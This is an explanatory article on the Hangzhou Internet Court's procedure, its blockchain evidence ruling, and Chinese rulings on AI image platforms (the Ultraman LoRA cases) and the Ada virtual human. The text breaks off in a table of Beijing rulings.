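# The Hangzhou Internet Court's rulings on generative AI and virtual humans

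## What is the Hangzhou Internet Court, and how does it use AI and blockchain?

The Hangzhou Internet Court is a trial court in Hangzhou, the eastern Chinese city where the e-commerce company Alibaba has its headquarters. It hears certain kinds of internet disputes and holds almost all of its hearings online. It opened on 18 August 2017 as China's first internet court. Two more opened in 2018, in Beijing on 9 September and in Guangzhou on 28 September.

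The Hangzhou Internet Court has ruled on several early Chinese disputes about artificial intelligence. In 2023 it ruled on the rights in a virtual human (a computer-generated figure that looks human), and in 2024 on a platform whose users trained image models to reproduce the superhero Ultraman. It also ruled on a dispute from 2025 about a chatbot that gave a user false information about a university.

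### Founding, jurisdiction and caseload

The court's founders were responding to a sharp rise in online disputes. Some district courts in Hangzhou had already experimented with hearing such cases over the internet. China's central leadership approved a specialised court in late June 2017, and it opened less than two months later to hear six kinds of dispute (Cao, 2017, *World's first internet court goes online in Hangzhou*). In September 2018 the Supreme People's Court, China's highest court, gave all three of China's internet courts a common list of eleven categories, including online shopping, online loans and online copyright.

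That list changed substantially on 1 November 2025. The Supreme People's Court explained that new and difficult online cases should go to the internet courts and routine ones to other district-level courts (张, 2025, *最高人民法院:调整完善互联网法院案件管辖范围*).

| Change in November 2025 | Civil disputes |
|---|---|
| Added | Online data; personal information and privacy; virtual property; online unfair competition |
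| Kept | Domain names; shopping contracts made through e-commerce platforms; online service contracts; public-interest suits by prosecutors |
| Moved to other courts | Online copyright; online loans; defective products bought online; traditional online torts such as damage to reputation |

A plain copyright suit over AI images, like the one that produced the Ultraman ruling, would now normally begin outside the internet courts. The text translated in China IP Law Update's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Strips Internet Courts of Jurisdiction* (2025) makes two exceptions. Internet courts keep cases they accepted before November, and a provincial high court may assign them further types of case if the Supreme People's Court agrees. The translator, Aaron Wininger, guessed that the Supreme People's Court might regard AI copyright law as settled. Figures from Guangzhou fit a more mundane explanation,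 that much of this work had become repetitive. According to 吴 (2026), in *云端司法护航8年*, the internet court there concluded 712 copyright cases about AI-generated content in 2025 and received nearly 600 bulk claims over AI-generated pictures, seven in ten of them from companies that enforce copyright commercially.

The Hangzhou court is at the lowest of China's four court levels. A party who loses there can appeal to the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court.

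By the end of August 2018, after its first year, the Hangzhou court had accepted 12,103 cases and concluded 10,646 (Zhou, 2018, *Judicial Interpretations of Provisions of the Supreme People's Court*). In April 2026, *从“面对面”到“屏对屏”数字技术重构司法新图景* (高, 叶 and 赵, 2026) put the total at more than 380,000 disputes resolved. The Beijing court had concluded over 245,000 lawsuits by September 2025 (Cao, 2025, *AI-related court cases surge in Beijing*). The last two totals may not measure the same thing, since "disputes resolved" can include matters the parties settled before trial.

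### The legal ideas behind the rulings

China has no dedicated AI statute. On 7 September 2026, the Supreme People's Court (最高人民法院) issued 24 articles of guidance on AI disputes, explaining in *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026) that judges should make full use of existing laws. The Hangzhou judges had been doing this for years, using a handful of general rules.

Court judgments in China do not bind later courts as precedents do in England or the United States. Chinese courts publish some decisions as "typical cases", which are persuasive guidance for other judges. A Hangzhou ruling can therefore influence judges in other cities, but they are free to disagree with it.

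Either of two rules could apply when a product or service causes harm. Under fault liability, in Article 1165(1) of the Civil Code, a defendant pays only if it acted wrongly or carelessly. Its duty of care is the set of precautions it is legally required to take, and failing to take them is fault. Under product liability, a producer pays for harm caused by a defective product even if it took every precaution. An injured chatbot user therefore has to prove carelessness only if fault liability applies.

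Copyright law distinguishes between direct and contributory infringement. Direct infringement is doing something reserved to the copyright owner without permission, such as copying a work, adapting it, or putting it online, which falls under the "right of communication through information networks". Contributory infringement is helping someone else infringe when one knows, or should know, about the infringement. A platform that only hosts users' uploads can often rely on a safe harbour, which protects it from liability for users' infringements if it meets certain conditions, chiefly removing material after a complaint.

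China's 2023 Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, a set of administrative rules, impose duties on companies that offer generative AI to the public. Judges can consider those duties when deciding how much care a company owed.

### From filing to judgment

A plaintiff files the complaint on the court's litigation platform. Plaintiffs who come to the courthouse can use self-service filing terminals and software that drafts the complaint. The parties then receive documents electronically, upload their evidence and object to each other's evidence. Under the Supreme People's Court's provisions (最高人民法院, 2018), internet courts normally complete every stage online, from accepting the case to announcing the judgment, though a judge may move some stages offline if a party asks or the case requires it.

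The hearing is usually a video call. The judge sits in a courtroom before a large screen that shows the plaintiff, the defendant and their lawyers in separate panels. 高 and colleagues report that more than 99% of the court's hearings take place online.

On 2 April 2018 the court introduced a second format, the asynchronous trial, in which the parties need not be present at the same time. The judge splits the hearing into stages (presenting evidence, challenging it and arguing), and each participant completes each stage when they choose within a set period. The platform logs every step. One judge recently used the format for a dispute over an online service contract between a party in Hangzhou and another in New York, so they didn't have to find a suitable hour across a twelve- or thirteen-hour time difference.

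In the early days, litigants worried that a judge who never had both sides in the room would test their stories less well, and that electronic evidence might leak. 浙江法治报 (2025), a Zhejiang legal newspaper, reports that Judge Sha Li and colleagues responded by spending months on a written procedure for the platform, which the national online litigation rules later adopted in full. Those rules, the Supreme People's Court's *Online Litigation Rules of the People's Courts* (2021), also restrict the asynchronous format. The parties may record and upload their parts of a hearing separately only in small-claims or simplified cases, and only if attending together is really difficult, everyone agrees, and the main facts and evidence are no longer in dispute, so the format is mostly unavailable where credibility matters most. The rules also forbid courts to force online litigation on anyone who has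 not consented.

Speed is the court's best-documented result. In its first year, an average hearing took 28 minutes and an average case 41 days, which Zhou describes as a saving of 60% over traditional procedure. In May 2025, the averages were 32 minutes and 39.2 days. For all three internet courts together, Xinhua's *China's online courts reduce case handling time by half* (2019) reported averages of 45 minutes and 38 days, with up to 98% of parties accepting the first judgment without appeal. None of these comparisons is controlled, and online shopping disputes are simpler than most lawsuits and would probably go faster in any court. The Hangzhou averages also moved little in seven years, while AI changed enormously, so whatever made the court fast was already in place by 2018.

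### Huatai Yimei v. Daotong

The court first became known in technology law for its ruling in a copyright case that did not involve AI. On 24 July 2017 the Hangzhou newspaper *City Express* printed a 3,010-word story about a mother who took her four-year-old son into the women's changing room at a swimming pool. A women's website run by a small Shenzhen company, Daotong, republished it the same day. The newspaper had licensed its online rights to Huatai Yimei, which sued Daotong for 6,200 yuan in damages and 2,500 yuan in lawyers' fees.

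Huatai Yimei had to prove what had stood on a web page that its owner could delete at any moment. The traditional method was to pay a notary to watch someone open the page. Huatai Yimei sent the address to Baoquan, a commercial evidence-storage service, and the translated judgment, Hangzhou Internet Court's *Hangzhou Huatai Yimei Culture Media Co., Ltd. v. Shenzhen Daotong Technology Development* (2019), records what happened next:

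1. At 16:28:47 on 25 August 2017 Baoquan's server opened the page and took a screenshot with Puppeteer, a free Google program that controls a web browser automatically. A second program, curl, fetched the page's source code. Both wrote logs of what they did.
2. Baoquan packed the screenshot, code and logs into one compressed file and calculated its SHA-256 hash, a short string that serves as the file's fingerprint.
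3. It recorded the hash on Factom, a public blockchain, at 16:29.
4. Factom summarised the whole block of entries in a single further hash and wrote that into the Bitcoin blockchain, in a block dated 27 August. The Bitcoin entry consists of a marker for Factom, the Factom block's number (103,140) and the summary hash.

A blockchain is a record stored as identical copies on many computers. Its entries are grouped into blocks, and each block contains a hash of the block before it. Altering an old entry therefore requires redoing every later block and getting the altered version onto the other computers.

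Judge Sha Li, who heard the case alone, examined this evidence in three parts. She first checked Baoquan's independence by comparing its operator's shareholders and business with those of Huatai Yimei and the newspaper, and found no connection. She then looked at how the evidence was captured. The server ran on Alibaba's cloud service and held official security certificates, the programs worked automatically and were open to anyone, and a forensic institute had confirmed the technical details. Finally, the court checked the blockchain record. It looked up the Factom entry and confirmed that its time fitted the logs, since the block covered the ten minutes from 16:24 and the entry was made at 16:29. It found the same summary hash on Bitcoin. It then downloaded the evidence file, ran it through an online hash calculator and got the hash stored on Factom.

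On 27 June 2018 the judge accepted the evidence and awarded 4,000 yuan. She also said that courts should not raise the standard for evidence because blockchain is new and complicated, or lower it because blockchain is hard to tamper with, an approach that lasted beyond the case. According to the Supreme People's Court's *Hangzhou Huatai Media Culture Media Co., Ltd. v. Shenzhen Daotong Technology Development* (2019), neither side appealed, and the case was the first in China to settle the legal effect of blockchain evidence.

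The case was an easy first test of blockchain evidence because Daotong did not deny republishing the story. It said that it had taken the text from the news portal Sina, credited the newspaper and deleted the page when the lawyers wrote. Its defences concerned ownership, fair use and the lack of profit, so no one seriously disputed that the capture was accurate. The forensic institute was also working for Baoquan's operator, so it was sensible for the court to repeat the searches itself. The case took 168 days from acceptance to judgment, four times the court's average.

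### What a matching hash proves

The same file always gives the same SHA-256 hash. Changing a single comma produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to build a different file with the same hash. So when the file in court matches the hash on the blockchain, the judge can conclude that it is the same file Baoquan hashed in August 2017. The blockchain establishes the date, since nobody could have added the entry later.

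A matching hash shows only that a file has not changed since the hash was recorded. If a plaintiff doctors a screenshot on Monday and records its hash on Tuesday, the forgery will still match. So will an honest screenshot of a page that someone set up to deceive the capturing software. *电子数据的技术性鉴真* (谢, 2022) distinguishes between two kinds of authenticity. Technical checks can determine whether electronic data is formally authentic, but they cannot guarantee that its content is true. In the Daotong case, the first two parts of the examination, on who made the capture and how, gave the judge reason to believe the page had really looked that way. The hash then showed that the capture had not been altered since it was recorded.

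### The judicial blockchain and the national rules

*In math we trust* (2018) reports that the court launched its own electronic evidence platform on 29 June 2018, two days after the judgment. A judicial blockchain followed in September. Unlike Bitcoin and Factom, which are open to anyone, the court's blockchain is a closed network. Approved institutions, including the court itself, notaries and forensic centres, hold copies of it. Users record hashes on the blockchain when they create a work or sign a contract, and if a dispute arises, the court's system compares the submitted file with the stored hash.

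Novelists were early users of the court's blockchain system. A "writers' village" in Hangzhou had contracts with 107 well-known online authors, who used to rely on screenshots as evidence, which courts often distrusted. Judge Wang Jiangqiao said in China Daily's *Hangzhou Internet court adopts blockchain to protect copyright of online literature* that everything stored in the system, including authorship, has legal effect. The record alone doesn't settle who wrote a book, however, because a plagiarist can register a stolen manuscript as easily as its author can. Early recording does make it much harder to fabricate evidence after a dispute begins, and it gives the earlier registrant a date to cite.

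Ten weeks after the Daotong judgment, the national 2018 provisions on internet courts took effect, letting those courts accept data authenticated by electronic signatures, time stamps, hash checks or blockchain. The 2021 Online Litigation Rules let every court accept blockchain evidence. If a technical check finds a match, the court may presume that nobody altered the data after it went onto the chain, unless contrary evidence overturns the presumption. The presumption does not cover whether the data was authentic before then. If the other side argues, with evidence or reasons, that it was already false, the court must look into it and can require the party relying on the data to prove where it came from. If that party can neither prove nor reasonably explain the source, and no other evidence supports the data, the court will not accept it as authentic.

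Critics think this still asks too much of the weaker side. 郭 (2026), in *区块链技术下数据存证的法律效力研究*, lists the unbalanced burden of proof among the unsolved problems, along with data that was false before it was recorded and the conflict between privacy and permanent storage. An ordinary defendant has little chance of discovering how a company's capture software went wrong years earlier. 郭 proposes varying the burden by type of storage, which seems better than applying one presumption to every type.

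### AI in the courtroom

The everyday tools that 高 and colleagues describe inside the Hangzhou court are modest: software that drafts complaints, and filing terminals and gates that recognise faces. Speech recognition for hearing transcripts is common across Chinese courts. The comparison of hashes is automatic but involves no AI. The averages of 32 minutes and 39.2 days cover the whole online procedure, so they don't measure how much time AI saves.

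Foreign accounts of the court often feature a "virtual judge", an on-screen figure that officials demonstrated to journalists in December 2019. In the demonstration, the figure asked the parties at a pre-trial meeting routine questions, such as whether they objected to a piece of evidence. It did not decide a case, and the demonstration does not show how the court works day to day.

Courts elsewhere in China use AI much more directly in producing judgments. Ferrari, Narang and Chien (2025) describe national and local systems that find similar cases and draft judgments, and contrast them with the more cautious and fragmented approach of American courts. The best-documented example is in Shenzhen, whose courts began using an AI system in June 2024 and had used it in more than 600,000 cases two years later, according to 第一财经's *AI参与深圳超60万件案件审理，司法公正如何保障？* (2026). Liu and Li (2025), in *How do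 judges use large language models?*, found that work there follows a fixed order, in which the judge reaches an initial decision, the model writes reasoning to support it, and the judge revises the text.

This order complies with a national rule of December 2022. 最高人民法院's *关于规范和加强人工智能司法应用的意见* (2022), the Supreme People's Court's opinions on AI in judicial work, bars AI from replacing judges however far the technology advances. AI output is for reference only, judges make every decision and bear responsibility for it, and users may decline the AI's help. Liu and Li expect the pattern to last. But writing out reasons is one way a judge discovers that a first impression was wrong, and a model that supplies fluent reasons for whatever the judge has decided makes that discovery less likely. It is unknown how often this changes an outcome.

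Another criticism, specific to Hangzhou, is that Alibaba supplies the court's technology while often being involved in its cases, as the legal blog Conflict of Laws has pointed out. In the court's defense, Alibaba does not decide anything as the supplier, appeals go to an ordinary court, and parties can ask to complete steps offline. But Judge Sha checked the shareholders of an outside evidence service before trusting it, and by that standard a litigant against Alibaba has reason to ask for similar assurance about the court's own system.

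The other two internet courts, in Beijing and Guangzhou, have built comparable systems, each with its own judicial blockchain. 人民法院报's *以“首善担当”回应“国之大者”* (2026) reports that the Beijing court has also set up nine judges' workstations in the city's technology districts and other business areas, and has held ten travelling court sessions on data disputes. Guangzhou has installed video booths for remote hearings, and in August 2026 a shared centre opened there to help all the city's courts with technical fact-finding, such as auditing algorithms and identifying AI-generated content. In a Guangzhou dispute over a Dragon Boat Festival illustration, the defendant produced a detection report that put the probability of AI generation at 99.65%. Judge Li Junsong said that such a report is useful only for reference, and that the court must still examine the picture's originality itself.

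## When does an AI platform answer for images its users make?

On 20 February 2024 Shanghai Xinchuanghua Cultural Development, which holds the exclusive Chinese licence for the Japanese superhero Ultraman, sued Hangzhou Shuimu Intelligent Technology in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Shuimu's website let users generate pictures with AI, train add-ons that taught an image model a new character, and share the results. Some users had trained add-ons for Ultraman. Xinchuanghua claimed 300,000 yuan for copyright infringement and unfair competition, according to the law firm CMS.

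On 25 September 2024, in case (2024) Zhe 0192 Min Chu 1587, the court found Shuimu liable for contributory infringement and awarded Xinchuanghua 30,000 yuan in total for its losses and reasonable expenses. Xinchuanghua appealed, challenging only the outcome on unfair competition (Lou 2025, *Develop-Fair Use for Artificial Intelligence*). The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court dismissed the appeal on 30 December 2024, in case (2024) Zhe 01 Min Zhong 10332.

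### How a LoRA reproduces a character

The add-ons were LoRAs (short for low-rank adaptation). An image model stores what it has learned in large tables of numbers, called matrices. Retraining all those numbers to draw one new character is slow and expensive. LoRA leaves them unchanged and trains a small correction instead:

W′ = W + BA

Here W is one of the model's original matrices, B and A are two smaller matrices that the user trains, and W′ is the matrix the model uses when the add-on is switched on. Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they contain 65,536 numbers, so the user trains one number for every 256 in W. Multiplying B by A gives a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which the software can add to W number by number.

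The drawback is that BA can change W in only eight independent directions. That would be far too few to train an image model from scratch, but the base model can already generate images, so a small set of pictures of one figure is enough to shift its output towards that figure. Lou compares the resulting file to a plug-in because it is small and anyone with the same base model can use it.

On Shuimu's site, a user uploaded Ultraman pictures, chose a base model, adjusted some settings and received a LoRA to keep or publish. Other users could then select that LoRA, type a prompt and get pictures of Ultraman. Users could also generate new images by uploading Ultraman pictures with a prompt.

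The court cared about LoRA because it changed what the platform could foresee. The judges said that an image generator's output is ordinarily random, and that the platform can neither identify nor control what a user will get. But an Ultraman LoRA produces the same recognisable figure every time, and hundreds of strangers can reuse the file. A LoRA is also much easier to police than a character that a large model has learned in its general training, because it is a separate file with a cover picture, and the platform can delete it without changing the base model.

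### Why Shuimu was liable

The court first considered direct infringement. Xinchuanghua relied on the right of communication through information networks, so the claim depended on who had put the pictures and models online. The users had done so, since they supplied the training images and decided whether to generate and publish anything. There was no evidence that Shuimu had joined with them in providing infringing works. The court's announcement, translated in China IP Law Update's *Hangzhou Internet Court* (2025), adds that the platform did not necessarily have to check users' training images or output in advance. It was liable only if it was at fault for the specific infringements.

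The judges first considered the type of service Shuimu provided. Shuimu had adapted an open-source model built by others for particular uses and sold the result to the public, so the judges expected it to know more than the model's original developers about what people did with it. Shuimu also made money from those uses by selling memberships and points, and it rewarded users for publishing models, sharing links and inviting friends.

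The infringement was hard to miss because Ultraman is famous and his pictures appeared on the site's homepage, under the headings "Recommendations" and "IP Works", and on the LoRAs' covers. Shuimu would have had a better excuse if the character had been obscure, or if users had kept the models in private accounts. Further infringing pictures were also foreseeable because the LoRAs' output was predictable.

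Finally, the court considered what precautions Shuimu had taken. Shuimu stated in its user agreement that it would not review uploads, and the law firm Hogan Lovells reports that the evidence did not clearly show that the platform had a complaint channel in a reasonably obvious place. After it was sued, Shuimu blocked some of the material and began reviewing content for intellectual property problems. The judges took this as proof that it could have done so earlier.

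That last inference is a little harsh, since it treats a platform's improvements as evidence against it. It is defensible here because the measures were ordinary and technically available at the time. The appeal judges counted the same measures in the platform's favor, as a sign of good faith, when they considered unfair competition.

Shuimu's main defence was the safe harbour. It said that it provided a neutral tool with many lawful uses, that users supplied all the Ultraman material, and that it had a procedure for removing infringing content after a complaint. But the safe harbour does not protect a platform that should have known about an infringement and did nothing, so the removal procedure was no defence once the court found that Shuimu should have known.

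The Hangzhou court had set a stricter standard in a 2022 case about NFTs, blockchain tokens that people trade as digital collectibles. A user had sold a cartoon called "Fat Tiger Vaccine" for 899 yuan on the platform Bigverse, although the picture still carried a social media watermark. According to WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, the court imposed a higher duty of care because the platform profited directly and had strong control over what it traded, and on appeal the Intermediate Court said that the platform should check the source of a work when a user creates the NFT. The Ultraman ruling did not require Shuimu to check everything in advance.

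A platform in Shanghai later avoided liability in a very similar dispute. On 3 November 2025 the Jinshan District People's Court held a user, Li, liable for training and publishing a LoRA of Medusa, a character in a Chinese animated series. According to the case summary *A Cultural Co., Ltd. v. A AI Company*, the court cleared the platform, which had warned its users, set up complaint and review systems, removed the models promptly and updated its screening.

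### The deletion order and the appeal

Besides money, Xinchuanghua wanted Shuimu to stop offering training for Ultraman models, delete every related model, image and piece of training data, and block the character and its keywords across the site. The court's order was narrower. Ma, Xu and Wu (2026), in *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*, report that Shuimu had to delete the infringing Ultraman pictures and LoRAs that users had generated and published, stop offering those LoRAs, and take necessary measures to prevent infringement.

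Lawyers give different reasons for the court's refusal to go further. Ma and colleagues say the court refused to order the deletion of training data because it thought training could be fair use, which copyright law permits without the owner's consent. Shanghai YaoWang Law Offices' *News Release* (2025) gives a simpler reason, that users may lawfully use Ultraman for study, research or their own enjoyment. The two explanations are compatible, but the second doesn't require a theory of AI training. Someone who keeps an Ultraman picture in a private folder may be doing nothing wrong, and an order to delete all such material would have affected that person too.

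The unfair competition claim offered Xinchuanghua a way to reach further. It listed 18 images and models that looked somewhat like Ultraman, and it objected to the training service itself as well as to particular pictures. The first court had declined to consider the claim because copyright law already provided a remedy. The appeal judges did consider it, and Hogan Lovells sets out why they rejected it:

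- The complaint about the 18 lookalikes still rested on the copyright in Ultraman. Unfair competition law supplements copyright law, and courts should not use it to judge the same infringement twice.
- Shuimu had not aimed its service at Ultraman. The site produced Ultraman models only when users supplied Ultraman material.
- There was not enough evidence that Shuimu had acted in bad faith or sought an improper advantage over competitors.

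Under this ruling, a platform can still lawfully offer a tool that can learn any character. Its liability depends on how it deals with the infringements it ought to notice.

### Did the court make AI training fair use?

CMS calls the case the first Chinese judgment to hold that training generative AI is fair use. The court did discuss the subject, dividing generative AI into four stages: data input, model training, content generation and use of the content. To help the technology develop, it favoured a relatively lenient approach to the first two stages and a stricter one to generation and use.

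The court reasoned that a developer training a model normally uses existing works to analyse them and extract patterns for making new ones (quoted at length in 叶, 赵 and 陆, 2026, *AI 纠纷解决（二）*). The software keeps the works only temporarily and does not show them to the public. Training may therefore count as fair use if there is no evidence that it is intended to use a work's original expression, has affected the work's normal use, or has unreasonably harmed the owner's interests.

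The court said only that training "may" be fair use, and attached conditions, so it did not rule that training is fair use. Lou points out that Shuimu never invoked the fair use article of the Copyright Law, so the judges raised the point themselves. The appeal judges would not comment on whether the users' copying was fair use, because Xinchuanghua had appealed only on unfair competition and the users were not defendants.

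Shuimu was liable because it had failed to deal with pictures and models that users had published, so the 30,000 yuan award did not depend on the judges' remarks about training either. At most, those remarks supported the refusal to order wider deletion.

Another difficulty is that Article 24 of the Copyright Law does not include AI training among its twelve permitted uses, and adds only "other circumstances" that laws or administrative regulations provide for. 叶 and colleagues note that this gives Chinese judges much less room than American judges, who weigh four open-ended factors. They see another possible defense for developers, since Chinese law has not treated purely temporary copies in a computer's memory as reproduction. A developer that stores a collection of works on disk could not use that defense.

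The court's reasoning fits LoRA training badly. A company that trains a base model on millions of pictures can plausibly say that it wants general patterns, but someone who trains a LoRA on Ultraman wants it to reproduce Ultraman. 張 and 王 (2025), in *從技術本位到利益平衡*, give the extreme case of a training set in which every item is the same work, so that the trained model would amount to a numerical version of that work. They conclude that targeted fine-tuning transforms its material much less than general training does. *生成式人工智能在机器学习中的合理使用问题* (2024) likewise accepts fair use in principle for general models but not for AI designed to imitate a particular target. The Shanghai court's treatment of Li fits this view, since it counted copying Medusa pictures to train the LoRA as infringement.

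The leniency towards training has support beyond Hangzhou. Du Changhui, a vice-president of the Beijing Intellectual Property Court, said in a 2025 speech that courts should make data easier to obtain and use for pre-training and give more weight to owners' rights when content is generated and distributed. The speech is not binding, however. *人工智能数据训练的合理使用路径证成* (2025) treats the Ultraman judgment as favouring fair use, but still considers the law uncertain enough to need legislation or an official judicial interpretation. In April 2026, some months before the Supreme People's Court issued its 2026 Opinions, 叶 and colleagues found no uniform practice among Chinese courts. The Ultraman judgment is best read as a persuasive remark in favour of general training, and it offers little support to people who train models on a single character.

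### The Guangzhou Ultraman case

Xinchuanghua had already won an Ultraman case in another internet court. On 8 February 2024, the Guangzhou Internet Court (2024) held the operator of an image generator directly liable for infringement (case no. (2024) Yue 0192 Min Chu 113). It may have been the first court anywhere to do so.

The facts were simpler than in the Hangzhou case. The defendant's website, called Tab in the judgment, generated pictures from text prompts. In late December 2023, Xinchuanghua entered the prompt "Ultraman" and got a picture identical to the original. It then asked for Ultraman with long hair and got that too. The court found that Tab's operator had infringed the rights to reproduce and adapt the work. It saw no need to rule separately on the right of communication because the same act was at issue.

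Tab's operator replied that it had only connected its site to another company's model. It still counted as a provider, because the Interim Measures define the term to include anyone who offers generative AI through such a connection, as the law firm King & Wood Mallesons explains in *China's First Case on AIGC Output Infringement*. The argument did defeat the request to delete Ultraman from the training data, since the operator had not trained any model.

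The court then named three precautions that the operator had failed to take, each of which it drew from the Interim Measures:

- a way for copyright owners to complain (Article 15);
- a warning to users not to infringe other people's rights (Article 4);
- a label identifying the pictures as AI-generated (Article 12).

These failures showed fault, and the court awarded 10,000 yuan. The operator had begun to filter keywords, but at the time of trial, other words associated with Ultraman still produced images of him. The court therefore ordered the operator to take further measures until Ultraman-related prompts no longer produced substantially similar pictures.

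Some of these precautions are only weakly linked to the harm. A complaint channel would have let Xinchuanghua report the problem sooner, and a warning might have discouraged a few users, but an "AI-generated" label does not change a copied image of Ultraman. Keyword filtering addresses the infringement much more directly.

### Facts or doctrine?

Ma and colleagues fairly describe the Hangzhou and Shanghai rulings as a consensus that platforms are not direct infringers when users supply the material and publish the results. They also include the Guangzhou ruling, but it does not fit because users in that case supplied only words. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Intellectual Property 2026*, therefore treat it as a case of direct infringement.

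Much of the difference comes from the facts. Shuimu's users uploaded pictures of Ultraman and published what they made, while a Tab user typed a name and the service produced the character's appearance. The rights at issue were different too. Shuimu's users clearly put the pictures online themselves, but it is much less obvious who copies a picture when a machine generates it on request, and the Hangzhou judges didn't have to decide that.

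The two courts still differ on doctrine. The Guangzhou court treated the operator as the copier and considered its precautions when deciding compensation, whereas the Hangzhou court treated a lack of precautions as part of the reason the platform was liable at all. The Hangzhou judges also described ordinary image generation as random and beyond the platform's control, which suggests that they might have hesitated to call Tab's operator a direct infringer. The Guangzhou facts count against that description. Tab produced Ultraman on request without any LoRA, so a base model can also be predictable when the character is famous enough.

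The main scholarly objection to the Guangzhou approach is that it treats a service as a publisher. 熊 (2025), in *生成式人工智能平台的著作权侵权责任*, traces the confusion to the Interim Measures, which define companies as providers of a "service" in Article 22 but give them the responsibilities of content producers in Article 9. 熊 argues that these administrative rules, which have public aims such as national security, should not decide who infringes copyright. The platform does not store the disputed picture in advance, cannot determine what the model will put in it, and delivers it to one user, who may or may not publish it. 熊 would therefore extend the existing rules for storage services and search engines to AI platforms, and require changes to a model only after a particular prompt had repeatedly produced infringing pictures.

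He is persuasive about the Interim Measures, because whether a company follows an administrative rule on labelling doesn't determine whether it has copied someone's work. The comparison with search engines is less convincing, because a search engine leads the user to a picture that someone else has posted, while Tab generated a picture that was not online until the user asked for it. The point that only one person receives the picture is also a better answer to a claim about communication to the public than to a claim about reproduction, which was the basis of the Guangzhou ruling.

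Jiang and Wu (2024) defend the Guangzhou court in *The world's first case involving a generative artificial intelligence*. They stress that a copyright owner usually cannot find out which pictures went into a model or how they led to a particular output. They argue that the court avoided this problem, which has troubled courts in Europe and America, by focusing on the duty of care and so shifting the burden of proving causation to the defendant. But they criticise the court for not first asking whether the generated pictures could themselves have copyright, a question the Beijing Internet Court had considered in 2023.

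This is a good reason to make the operator explain itself, but it does not show that the operator is the direct infringer. Hangzhou's approach gives the owner much of the same benefit. Xinchuanghua did not have to trace Ultraman through Shuimu's model, because the character was visible on the homepage. That approach would help an owner less against a service like Tab, which shows no gallery and where an infringing picture may be seen only by the person who asked for it.

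## Who holds the rights in a virtual human?

The Ultraman cases were about who was responsible for copying a character whose owner was known. Ownership of a virtual human is less obvious because several people contribute to it. Designers draw the face, an actor or a program supplies the movements, and the voice may come from someone else. In April 2023, the Hangzhou Internet Court decided which of these contributions the law protects. The case, (2022) Zhe 0192 Min Chu 9983, was China's first lawsuit over a virtual human.

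### The Ada case

Mofa, a Shanghai technology company also known as Xmov, created a lifelike figure called Ada in 2019. A human actor moved Ada through motion capture, in which cameras or sensors record a person's movements and software transfers them to a digital body. According to Dao Insights' *China sees its first legal dispute over virtual humans*, the actor moved Ada in real time, and Ada first appeared in a live broadcast at a journalists' festival in Qingdao in November 2019.

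Mofa released two videos of Ada in October and November 2019. In July 2022 a Hangzhou company posted both on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, to market its products. It did not credit Mofa, and the footage carried a different company's logo.

Mofa sued for infringement of copyright, performers' rights and video producers' rights, and for false advertising, and won. Song and Chan, of King & Wood Mallesons, report that the court ordered the defendant to pay compensation and to "eliminate the impact", which usually means publishing a correction. The defendant appealed to the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court, which upheld the judgment, according to the abstract of *Rights Associated with Virtual Digital Human Content* (2025) in *GRUR International*.

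The size of the award is uncertain. Dao Insights and Jing Daily's *Ada Who?* reported 500,000 yuan, while the journal's abstract confirms compensation for losses and reasonable expenses but gives no sum. 500,000 yuan would be almost 17 times what the same court awarded Ultraman's licensee the following year, so the press may have reported the amount Mofa claimed rather than the amount awarded.

### Which parts of Ada the law protects

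The court first held that a virtual human such as Ada is, to some extent, only a tool that authors use, and so cannot be an author (summarised in China Justice Observer). Meta-Guide's *chinas layered legal architecture for avatar and ai intellectual property* adds that the judges classed Ada as "weak AI" because human operators determined everything it did. The Copyright Law also limits authorship to natural persons, legal persons and unincorporated organisations. The court later took a similar view of chatbots when it held that an AI cannot make a promise of its own.

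Ada was not a performer either. Performers have neighbouring rights, which protect people who perform, record or broadcast works rather than create them. Ada's gestures were the actor's, shown on a digital body, so Ada gave no separate performance to protect.

Copyright protects Ada's appearance. The court treated the figure as a work of art because people had chosen its lines, colours and overall design, and the rights belonged to Mofa as its creator. A company that copies Ada's face into a new video therefore infringes Mofa's copyright even if it uses none of Mofa's footage.

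The court classed one of the two videos as an audiovisual work and the other as a video recording. An audiovisual work needs originality, for example in its script, camera work or editing, and has full copyright. The producer of a video recording, which lacks that originality, has a narrower neighbouring right that includes control over putting the recording online. Mofa held the rights in both videos, so the Douyin posts infringed whichever class a video fell into.

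The court also found that the posts infringed a performer's right. Ada could not hold such a right, so the protected performance was the actor's. A company can sue over an actor's movements because of Article 40 of the Copyright Law. Under that article, someone who performs as part of a job keeps the right to be named and to prevent distortion of the performance. The other rights are allocated by contract, and if the contract doesn't cover them, they go to the organisation that assigned the performance.

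The false advertising claim concerned a separate wrong from copyright infringement. The defendant used the videos to sell its own products under another company's logo, and viewers could easily have thought that Ada was that company's work. If it had reposted the videos with Mofa's name on them, it could have infringed copyright without misleading anyone. This difference explains why Mofa's unfair competition claim succeeded, while a later one by the Ultraman licensee failed because it mostly repeated a copyright complaint.

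### What changes when software moves the figure

A human actor performed Ada's movements, but software can now generate a figure's speech and gestures without one. Most of the court's reasoning would still apply. The figure's design remains a work of art if people designed it. The producer of a recording keeps the neighbouring right, which comes from making the recording, regardless of who or what appears in it. False advertising depends on what customers are led to believe, so how the figure is animated makes no difference.

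The performer's right would disappear if no person performed. This matters most for unscripted livestreams, where the performance may be the most valuable part and the footage may be too plain to count as an audiovisual work. The company could still sue over the figure's design and the recording, but it would have little protection against a competitor that used a different face and copied only how the figure moved and talked.

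It is harder to determine who holds the rights in figures that combine the two methods. A program trained on one actor's recorded movements can produce gestures the actor never made. The actor's right covers performances he or she gave, so it probably does not extend to the new gestures. An actor who wants payment for them should ask for it in the contract.

The "weak AI" reasoning is also less convincing for such figures, because no operator decides each gesture in advance. But the figure would still not be an author, since the Copyright Law's list of possible authors excludes it however independently it behaves. That exclusion is a firmer basis for the result than the court's description of Ada as a tool.

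### Three rulings from Beijing

The Beijing Internet Court has ruled on three related disputes, each of which protected a different contribution.

| Ruling | Who won | What the court protected | Award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li v. Liu, November 2023 | A user of an image generator | The user's creative choices | 500 yuan |
| AI voice case, April 2024 | A voice actor | A real person's recognisable voice | 250,000 yuan |
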